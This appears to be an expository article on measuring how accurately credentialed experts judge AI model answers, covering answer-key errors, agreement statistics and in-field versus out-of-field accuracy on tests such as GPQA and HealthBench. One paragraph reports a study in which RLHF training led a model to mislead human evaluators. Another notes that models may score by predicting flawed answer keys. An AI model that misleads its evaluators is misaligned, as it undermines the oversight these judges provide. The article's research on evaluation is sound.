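# How accurately credentialed experts judge frontier AI answers, inside and outside their subfield

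## Measuring whether an expert's judgment is correct

Companies that build large language models pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and mathematicians to judge what the models write. They choose these credentialed experts for a formal qualification, such as a doctorate, a medical licence or admission to the bar. The expert reads a question and a model's answer, often with the reasoning behind it, and decides whether the answer is correct. Developers use these verdicts to test new models and to train models, so a mistaken verdict can distort a published score or a model's later behaviour. Most experts work in a narrow subfield, such as stochastic analysis within mathematics, and the questions they judge may fall inside it or well outside it.

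Developers need expert judges because the models have advanced so far. Far fewer people can tell whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has misread a statute or dropped a term in a derivation than can check a sum. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. At Mercor, an American firm that places experts with AI laboratories, average pay is $111 an hour, and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* says experts there write problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Conditions vary. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor says a client sharply cut the time it allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. An expert's hurried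 judgment may well be worse than the same expert's considered one, and a developer can't tell from a credential which one it has paid for.

The simplest verdict an expert can give is whether a whole answer is right or wrong. A step label is a verdict on one step of a written solution, and it shows where an argument fails. Experts can also rank two or more answers by quality. Rankings are quick to collect, but they don't show whether any answer is correct, since the better of two wrong answers still ranks first.

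### Answering, judging and agreeing

Three quantities pass for "expert accuracy", and studies often report one of them as if it were another.

Answering accuracy is the share of questions that an expert gets right when working from the question alone. Judging accuracy is the share of answers shown to an expert on which the expert's verdict is right. An expert can be better at either one. A chemist may see at once that a proposed structure is impossible without being able to work out the correct one, or may accept a fluent but wrong derivation of a structure they could have worked out themselves. Developers buy answers as well as verdicts. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions, at about two hours a question, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

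*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two doctors could find errors in clinical notes. About half the notes contained one deliberately inserted error, and the doctors were asked whether each note had an error and in which sentence. They were right about whether there was an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time, and about the sentence 65.9% and 66.8% of the time. Part of the first doctor's higher score on the first question therefore came from notes where the doctor correctly said there was an error but picked the wrong sentence, a mistake that would have been missed if the doctors had been asked only whether each note had an error.

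The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is popular because researchers can compute it without knowing which verdicts are correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had a second judge grade about a tenth of some 5,000 model-written proofs. The judges agreed on 90.4% of them, and the paper lists that figure as the human score in a table of judging accuracy, above the scores of AI judges. Similarly, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares 95.7% agreement between experts and an AI annotator with 92.6% among the experts themselves, and concludes that the annotator works within the range of human expert judgment. That may be true, but these agreement rates don't show how often anyone was right.

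A model can agree with the average of two experts' ratings more closely than the experts agree with each other, because averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, warns against taking this as a sign that the model outperforms the experts.

### What a verdict can be compared with

To measure judging accuracy, a researcher needs something to stand in for the truth. There are four usual candidates, and each can mislead.

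The cheapest way to check an expert's judgment is to compare it with an answer key, a record of the answers taken as correct. Keys contain mistakes even for easy questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found 26 too badly written to keep and one with the wrong recorded answer. They inspected only questions on which at least one model had disagreed with the key, so the true count may be higher. Keys written by experts can be worse. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinicians' reference notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

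What a faulty key does to a judge's score depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes. For right-or-wrong verdicts there is an exact identity, which *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) proves in the course of an unrelated classification problem:

measured error = judge's true error + key's error − 2 × (share of items on which both are wrong)

A judge scored against an answer key looks more accurate than he is whenever he shares more than half of the key's errors. This is a real possibility when the judge and the author of the key learned from the same textbooks. For example, suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of items and the key is wrong on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items, and the judge appears to be wrong on 14%. If both are wrong on 4%, the judge appears to be wrong on only 7%.

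The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers commonly measure new malaria tests against expert microscopy. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that an individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown, and that ignoring the microscopist's errors can make the new test look less accurate than it is.

A planted error avoids some of this, because the researcher knows where it is. But the test then covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. In part of *MEDEC*, each inserted error had to contradict at least two other passages in the note, so a careful reader could in principle catch it from the inconsistency alone. Natural errors may not contradict anything else in the note. Fox and colleagues tested an AI judge on pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean, and it scored the flawed note lower in 0.939 of pairs with constructed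 errors but 0.827 of pairs with errors that physicians had curated. No cut-off score chosen on the constructed notes carried over to notes from commercial products. The rest of the item also has to be correct, because a doctor who reports a natural error that the researcher missed in a supposedly clean note loses a mark.

When there is no answer key, researchers often rely on consensus, either taking the majority verdict or adjudicating disagreements through further review. The quality of that consensus depends on the standard applied. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, reports that between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contain a verified failure, depending on the standard. The same verdicts from a doctor could therefore look too lenient under one standard and too strict under another. In some domains experts have good reasons to differ, and *When Large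 Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that their annotations should not then count as ground truth. If a judge's own verdict went into the consensus, the researcher is also partly comparing that verdict with itself.

The strongest reference is a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. This check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question somebody meant to ask. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks over five Lean problem sets and their variants and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample or with assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Some defects come from quirks of Lean. Its subtraction of natural numbers stops at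 zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a literal translation can change a problem's meaning without warning. Other defects were there before the translation. One source problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy had two variables swapped in its stated solution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) also reports misprints that spread through the literature as papers copy one another.

Even the most closely watched machine-checked proof needed human judgment. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the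 proof. Software could do nearly all the work of checking the last three, but the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory to vet the statement. The great merit of this method is that the statement is far less for experts to judge than 17 million lines.

Formal proofs are also limited as a way to score experts, because they show only that a theorem is true. Experts usually judge a particular informal argument, which can be bad even when the theorem is true.

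### False acceptance and false rejection

Once a researcher has settled on a reference, each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert judges it correct** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Expert judges it wrong** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the expert accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the expert rejects. Medical statisticians use two related measures, sensitivity and specificity. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) defines sensitivity as the chance that a test is positive in someone who has the disease, and specificity as the chance that it is negative in someone who does not. If the expert is the test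 and an error in the answer is the disease, sensitivity is one minus the false acceptance rate and specificity is one minus the false rejection rate.

A single accuracy figure combines how often an expert accepts wrong answers with how often they reject correct ones, so it depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose an expert accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the expert judges 92.5% of them correctly, and about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 500 are wrong, the same expert judges 82.5% correctly, and 24% of the accepted answers are wrong. Accuracy figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report the share of wrong answers.

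A study that contains only flawed items cannot measure false rejection, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every error. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and gave them trial reports with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, which is strong evidence about missed errors but not about false rejection.

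### What agreement implies about error

Agreement does carry some information about accuracy, and with enough assumptions it yields an error rate. Suppose two judges give right-or-wrong verdicts, each errs with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability (1 − p)², and also when both are wrong, with probability p². So the agreement rate is

a = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p + 2p²

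and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Substituting the 90.4% agreement rate from *The Open Proof Corpus* into the equation gives an error rate p of about 5%. The paper reports the same figure and states that it assumes independence. About 500 proofs had two graders, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 3.6% to 6.5%. The equation also has a second solution, near 95%, because two judges who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right. Ruling out that solution requires information beyond the agreement rate.

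Assuming that both judges have the same error rate does little harm, but whether their errors are independent matters much more. In simulations of medical tests, Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of the tests' accuracy. They give two reasons why the assumption tends to fail: severe cases are easy for every test to detect, and tests that work by the same mechanism fail on the same patients. Both reasons also apply to experts. A blatant mistake in a proof is obvious to every reader, while all of them may miss a subtle one, and two people with the same training are likely to miss the same mistakes.

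Errors that judges share can make the formula underestimate their error rate by more than half. Suppose 6% of items contain an error that no judge sees, and each judge errs independently on 5% of the rest. The judges always agree on the first 6%, because both are wrong, and they agree on the other 94% with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Overall agreement is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.905, or about 91%, slightly higher than in the real data. The formula then gives an error rate of 4.7%, while the true rate is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05, or about 11%.

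The identity for faulty keys explains the gap. Put a second judge in the place of the key, rearrange, and the result holds with no assumption of independence:

average error of the two judges = half the disagreement rate + share of items on which both are wrong

The data show only how often judges disagree, which sets a minimum for their error rate. At 90.4% agreement, that minimum is 4.8%. Researchers have derived similar bounds for larger groups. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) uses a bound by Smyth for cases where the truth is unknown, and *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves a maximum for average accuracy when annotators tend to be right on the same items. For two judges with 90.4% agreement, that maximum is 97.6%, which is looser than the 95.2% implied by the 4.8% minimum error rate. None of these bounds sets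 a maximum error rate, because judges who agree may be making the same mistakes.

Researchers can estimate experts' accuracy by checking a sample of their judgments against a more reliable standard. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends that experts inspect enough items to estimate the error rate with a confidence interval, and criticises choosing the sample size ad hoc. If the true error rate is 5%, inspecting 300 random items gives an estimate accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The inspectors need more time or better tools than the original judges had, or they will miss the same errors.

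### Correcting for guessing

Scores on multiple-choice questions need one more adjustment, because people who do not know the answer are sometimes right by luck. If an expert knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of success, the expected score is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance reduces a score of 70% to 60% on questions with four options and to 40% on questions with two. A verdict of right or wrong is also a choice between two options. When half the items are wrong, the chance level is 50%, so the two doctors' scores of 79.6% and 71.6% in *MEDEC* fall to about 59% and 43%.

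The correction for guessing assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but experts rarely do either. Someone who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers outright. A tempting wrong option can instead push a score below chance.

Agreement between judges also needs to be corrected for chance. Two judges who never read the answers, and who each accept 95% of them at random, will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, has the same form as the correction for guessing. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For those two judges, kappa is zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar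 case with three AI evaluators of medical answers. On one criterion they gave nearly every answer the same label, so raw agreement was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which few answers were the exceptions. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 43% of the proofs were correct. If the judges accepted about that share, kappa is around 0.8, and their 90.4% agreement is well above what chance would produce. Like raw agreement, however, kappa does not detect errors that the judges share.

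## Testing specialists on questions in their own field

Much of the evidence on how accurate specialists are in their own field comes from tests in which they answer questions. The most cited is GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, which David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released in November 2023 as a test for AI models. Its four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry are hard enough that a clever outsider with a search engine should fail. Such questions are also hard to check, so the team first had specialists answer one another's questions to find out whether the questions had right answers.

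### GPQA and its 65%

A specialist wrote each question, and two others in the same domain then tried to answer it. The writer could revise the question once, after the first of the two had tried it. Three skilled non-experts also tried each question with web access, and they got 34% right, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough estimate allows half an hour to write a question, a quarter of an hour for each expert's attempt and twenty minutes for each non-expert's, which makes two hours, or about $200, per question. The whole set cost around $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. The non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes on a question, partly because the team offered them large bonuses for right answers. So the experts were probably working fairly fast on problems that a colleague had made hard on purpose.

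The in-field validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. People usually quote this as expert accuracy, but strictly it is an agreement rate between a validator and a writer, and either of them could be wrong when they differ. The team read through all the validators' responses to find out which. In a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had said or described how they had made a mistake. Counting those as questions on which the two experts really agreed gives

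0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

That leaves 26% of the questions unexplained. Some are bad questions, with a wrong key, ambiguous wording or no right answer. Others are good questions that the validator got wrong without realising or admitting it. Two people in the same subdomain can know quite different things. One organic chemist may use a class of catalysts every day while another hasn't thought about it since an exam. If every unexplained mismatch came from a bad question, and no validator matched a bad key by accident, the validators were right on 65 of every 74 sound questions, or 88%. If none of the mismatches came from bad questions, they were right on 65%. GPQA's data aren't enough to place the true figure within that range.

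A validator who admits a mistake and accepts a colleague's answer key has not necessarily checked the key. One physics question referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only quantum channels, the maps that turn one state into another, have such operators. The first validator did not choose the recorded answer, called this a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that the wording was wrong. The first validator's concession was still fair, because the intended option could be worked out by elimination.

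### Telling bad questions from expert mistakes

In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered the same 600 four-option questions about why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does. The answer key came from published papers, which the chemists saw only afterwards. They averaged 73.3% correct, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%.

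Eight chemists answered each question. If a question has a second defensible answer, the experts who miss the recorded one should tend to choose it. Two or three chemists were wrong on 414 of the questions, and on 321 of those they did not all pick the same wrong option. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced about the same number of disagreements, so there is little sign that second defensible answers drew their votes. The recorded answer also got the most votes on 99.7% of the questions. The 27% shortfall here therefore seems to come mostly from the chemists' own mistakes.

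One of those chemists, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry, marked each question as inside or outside his main research area. He scored 94.1% on the questions inside it and 42.3% on the rest, so measured accuracy can depend heavily on how narrowly "in-field" is defined. This is one person's result, and because he marked the questions while answering them, he may have been more likely to mark hard ones as outside his area. Still, GPQA matched its validators to questions by domain, so its 65% may average higher scores within their specialties and lower scores elsewhere in their domains.

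Answer keys in physics are much less reliable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty members and graduate researchers to find out why models had apparently failed problems from the experts' own subfields. One of the six collections they audited was CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems in condensed matter theory. The auditors repaired 29 and discarded one. Some repairs only stated a convention, but without it a competent physicist could have reached a different answer and been marked wrong. Across three collections drawn from public exercises and exams, auditors traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty question, key or grading program, and four to the model. The team had picked those cases because a strong model failed every attempt at them, which favors faulty questions, so the proportion doesn't apply to a random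 sample. The result does mean that a strong model's disagreement with a key is weak evidence against the model.

For the same reason, an expert who disagrees with the answer key may be right, so it makes sense to have someone recheck the disputed answers before dismissing a physicist who scores 65%.

### The Diamond subset

GPQA removed many bad questions by selecting a 198-question subset called Diamond. A question qualified if both in-field validators gave the same answer as its writer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The team guessed that few bad questions remained, but they never measured how often a validator reaches the recorded answer for the wrong reason. Experts later re-checked the subset for a dataset called FindTheFlaws.

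This selection also inflates the original validators' scores, because the team chose the questions by looking at their answers. Suppose every question is sound and each validator has a 65% chance of getting it right, independently of the other. Both are right on 42% of the questions, and exactly one is right on another 45.5%. If the one who was wrong admits the mistake in a quarter of those cases, another 11% of the questions are kept. The two validators score 89% on the questions kept, but a new, equally able pair would still score 65% on them.

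The original validators scored 81.3% on Diamond, according to LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results. Neither that score nor the 65% figure shows what other specialists would score. The 65% comes from the full collection before any filtering, although Artificial Analysis attributes it to the 198 Diamond questions.

A fair baseline needs new people, so in 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions as a comparison for its model o1. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress. OpenAI has since given the expert baseline as 70%. The new experts scored about eleven points lower than the original validators, as one would expect without the selection effect, though they may also have differed in effort or in how well they fitted the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024)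 describes them only as experts with PhDs and does not report how closely their specialties matched the questions. The company added that o1's result did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects.

With 198 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, varied the prompt and settings for one model on Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%, none of them significantly different. Scores vary far more by subject. On a single attempt, o1 got 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry, so a comparison with "experts" in general averages together a large lead in one science and possibly no lead in another.

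Models have since scored far above the human baseline. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its combined index that month for the same reason, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

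Scores this high may exceed the share of questions that are valid. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond, or some 16 questions, may be invalid, but a model scoring 96.3% misses only about seven. If the estimate is right, the model gives the answer in the key to around nine invalid questions. It may have seen the questions in training, or it may be able to guess the question writers' mistakes, which are often predictable, such as typing slips or common misconceptions. Once a score exceeds the share of valid questions, further gains reflect the model's ability to predict the key more than its knowledge of science.

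### Why virologists scored 22%

Specialists did far worse on a newer test, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), than on GPQA, even though the questions matched their expertise more closely. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test and describes it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

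For the human baseline, virologists named the methods they knew best and received questions matched to them. They averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that they had internet access, so closed-book conditions do not explain the score. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions.

The contrast with GPQA comes partly from the tests' different scoring scales. Blind guessing on GPQA earns 25%, more than these specialists scored, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable as measures of knowledge. The subject matter also differs. Laboratory troubleshooting relies on things people learn at the bench or from colleagues, and someone who has used a method for years may have seen only some of the ways it fails.

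SecureBio explains the virologists' 22.1% score by how the answer key was made. Each recorded answer is the consensus of a few virologists on the right way to solve a problem, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. This explanation is plausible, and a virologist who departs from the consensus may still have a workable fix. SecureBio also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. But random errors in the key can't explain the whole result, because o3 could not then have reached the recorded answer about twice as often as the specialists.

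Specialists may also score badly because nobody could know the answer. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They sorted the questions into 33 subfields and gave each one to someone who worked in that subfield. Three quarters of these experts held doctorates, and they were right about 20% of the time. Building the collection took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question, so hasty question writing probably doesn't explain the low score.

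The experts in *SciPredict* knew which questions they could answer. Each rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Their average of 20% therefore greatly understates how reliable an expert is when allowed to say "I can't tell". The models scored between 14% and 26% overall, and their own ratings had little relation to their accuracy. Anyone collecting expert verdicts should probably collect a similar rating with each one, although Sehwag and colleagues tested these ratings on predictions, not verdicts.

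### From answering to judging

Experts who score 70% on Diamond will not necessarily be 70% accurate when they judge a model's answers, even in simple cases, because their accuracy as judges also depends on what they do when unsure.

If an expert answers 70% of four-option questions correctly and rejects any model answer that differs from his own, he will reject 30% of correct answers. He will also accept 10% of wrong ones, if his mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If he instead knows 70% of the answers and trusts the model nine times in ten on the rest, he will reject 3% of correct answers and accept 27% of wrong ones. When half the model's answers are wrong, his judging accuracy is 80% in the first case and 85% in the second. Most of his errors are rejections of correct answers in the first case and acceptances of wrong answers in the second.

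An expert who insists on his own judgment does very badly when the model is very good. If 96.3% of its answers are correct, about nine in ten of his rejections will be mistaken. Deferring to the model gives much better overall accuracy, but it lets through more than a quarter of the rare wrong answers, which the developer is paying him to find.

Neither policy allows for what an expert can learn from the answer itself, which often helps. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a finished sudoku is trivial to check, though it may take a long time to solve. But Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. An answer key makes checking easy, but developers hire experts largely for questions that have no trusted key.

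In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike grants that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but argues that if another model points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. This argument works well for rejecting wrong answers, since one confirmed error is enough. To accept a long answer, however, a judge has to be satisfied that it contains no errors, including any that no one has pointed out. In an extreme example from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will. A judge can send obscure work back for a plainer version, but only if he notices that he hasn't understood it.

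GPQA offers a little evidence that experts sometimes find it easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. Some validators answered incorrectly but could see where they had gone wrong when they read a colleague's answer. They admitted such mistakes in about 9% of attempts. They also had good reason to trust the colleague's answer, and an expert judging a model's wrong answer doesn't have that help.

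Experiments on models are more direct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of error-finding in solutions to hard mathematics problems, found that when models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is easier than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step scores exactly the share of steps that were right, and it beats that share as soon as it catches more bad steps than it wrongly flags. The result also covers only models, so it does not show whether a chemist who scores 70% on questions would do better at judging answers.

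Persuasive answers may make people worse at judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Thirty-five freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, read a passage and a model's argument for one of two answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They made errors at a higher rate after the model had this training. They weren't credentialed experts and had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experts, but a specialist who is paid by the task and working outside his narrow area is in a somewhat similar position.

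Explanations can mislead without any such training. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document, with different kinds of help. Model-written explanations saved them time but led them to rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones. Relevant passages from the document also saved time, and were a better compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks. For complex checks, people may have been most accurate with the whole document.

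Developers could find out with modest effort how their own experts' ability to answer questions relates to their ability to judge answers. Chen and colleagues had each chemist answer before showing the supporting evidence. A developer could likewise record an expert's answer and confidence before revealing the model's answer, then have the same expert judge it. Comparing the expert's answer with the later verdict could show whether the model's argument led the expert to correct a mistake or make one.

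## Matching experts to questions: what is lost outside the specialty

A developer with thousands of model answers to judge can rarely find a specialist in the exact topic of each one. A question about lipid membranes may go to a credentialed biochemist who works on enzymes, or to any available credentialed chemist. It is hard to estimate how much accuracy is lost, because the best-known evidence comes from questions written to be hard for outsiders.

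### Outsiders on GPQA

GPQA's outsiders, people at doctoral level in other domains, had web access and spent over half an hour on each question. They scored 34% against the specialists' 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Correcting for guessing makes the contrast starker:

in-field: (65 − 25) / 75 ≈ 53%

out-of-field: (34 − 25) / 75 = 12%

By this estimate, the outsiders, even with a search engine, knew less than a quarter as many answers as the specialists did. The gap may be wider on sound questions. GPQA's experts never reached agreement on 26% of the questions. If those were all faulty and both groups did equally well on them, the whole 31-point gap came from the other 74%, where it would be 31 / 0.74, or about 42 points.

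These scores are for answering questions, but they give some idea of the mistakes an outsider would make as a judge. Suppose again that a judge trusts the model nine times in ten when he doesn't know the answer. A specialist who knows 53% of the answers will accept 42% of the model's wrong ones, while an outsider who knows 12% will accept 79%. Yet if the model is right 96% of the time, the specialist's verdicts are 94% accurate and the outsider's 88%, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the outsider is nearly as good.

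The gap between 65% and 34% on GPQA doesn't estimate the loss on ordinary questions, because the question writers were trying to defeat experts from other fields. A chemistry question that a clever physicist could settle with a search counted as a failure, so the collection lacks the kind of question on which outsiders do well. Both figures come from the collection before any filtering, so the bias lies in what the writers set out to write, not in which questions the team kept.

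Outsiders could lose much less accuracy on a more ordinary mix of questions. Suppose any scientist can settle six in ten of a developer's questions with a search, and that specialists get 95% of those right and outsiders 90%. Suppose also that both groups score the same on the other four in ten as they did on GPQA. Specialists would then score 83% overall and outsiders about 68%, a gap about half as large as on GPQA.

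The objection is weaker for developers who mostly need hard questions judged. Frontier models already answer most easy questions correctly, so a developer who pays experts $100 an hour or more is likely to give them hard ones. Those questions may resemble GPQA more than an ordinary mix. Experts working outside their specialty can also get much better help from AI models now than people searching the web could in 2023. But a judge who uses one model to check another may repeat the checking model's mistakes.

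### Doctors and neuroscientists on less selected questions

HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, is closer to the grading work that developers pay for. Doctors read a model's reply to a health question and decided whether it met a stated criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference. The estimated effect would change the disagreement rate by only about 0.2 of a percentage point, well within chance.

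Sampling error is small with so many verdicts, but the method for deciding who was in-field is weak. The doctors were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each question, then inferred each doctor's specialty from the questions that doctor had graded most often. On average, the most common specialty covered only 42% of a doctor's cases. If many of the inferred specialties are wrong, the supposed specialists include many outsiders, and the measured difference between the groups will be smaller than the real one. Borgohain and Mariathas say that their test could have missed a real difference.

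A second problem is that they measured disagreement, not accuracy. If outsiders trust answers more than specialists do, they could accept more wrong answers without disagreeing more often.

The questions also favour outsiders more than GPQA's do. Just over half are in family medicine, internal medicine or emergency medicine, and most doctors have some training in those areas, so a dermatologist judging advice about a fever is not really an outsider. The null result is therefore compatible with a large loss on questions about, say, rare eye diseases.

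Missing information seems to matter more than specialty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when doctors had found no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no such difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can often fix it for less than it costs to hire a better-matched doctor.

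Each item in the neuroscience test BrainBench has a known right answer. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from a journal and made a second version of each with a different but still coherent result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. They did not select items to be hard for people outside the specialty. Participants chose the version they thought was real, then used sliders to rate their confidence and their expertise on that item.

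The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis averaged ten years of experience, although about 40% were still students. They chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the top fifth of answers to each item, ranked by self-rated expertise, were counted, accuracy rose to 66.2%. The other four fifths must therefore have been about 62.7% accurate, 3.5 points lower.

That difference is small and uncertain. Each participant saw six of the 200 human-written items, so about five people answered each item, and the top fifth is roughly one person per item. With about 200 answers in that group, the 95% margin on the difference is about seven points either way. The data are consistent with no benefit from expertise and also with a benefit of ten points.

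Language models averaged 81.4% on the same test, so even the self-described experts missed a good deal that could have been predicted. Perhaps expertise in a topic helps little in guessing how an experiment came out. Luo and colleagues also dropped every answer from someone who recognised the study. That makes sense for a test of prediction, but it removes one of a specialist's real advantages, since a specialist judging a model's claim about a paper may well have read the paper.

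There is little direct evidence on how accurately experts judge model answers outside their specialty. A developer could produce some by giving the same answers, with errors already confirmed, to experts inside and outside the relevant specialty. Each group would need to judge about 350 wrong answers to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong answers accepted. A model that errs 4% of the time would have to write nearly 9,000 answers to produce 350 different wrong ones, so the developer would probably have to collect wrong answers deliberately.

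### How far outside the field

"Out-of-field" can describe at least three degrees of distance from an expert's specialty. A physicist judging a chemistry answer comes from another discipline. An electrochemist judging an answer about drug synthesis shares the discipline but works in another subfield. An organic chemist may have to judge an answer on a topic in organic chemistry that they hardly know.

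| Test | Where the outsiders were | Inside | Outside | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | In another domain | 65% | 34% | 53% and 12% |
| ChemExplain, one chemist | Elsewhere in chemistry | 94.1% | 42.3% | 92% and 23% |
| BrainBench | Elsewhere in neuroscience, by self-rating | 66.2% | 62.7% | 32% and 25% |

The biggest drop here is within a single discipline. The chemist in ChemExplain scored 52 points lower on chemistry questions outside his research area than on those inside it. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks differ and the chemist sorted his own questions. His overall score was between 68% and 80%, so he must have placed between half and about three quarters of the questions inside his area. That is a lot for one specialty, so his sorting may have exaggerated the gap. Even so, a developer who checks only that a judge is "a chemist" can't assume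 that the judge is in-field.

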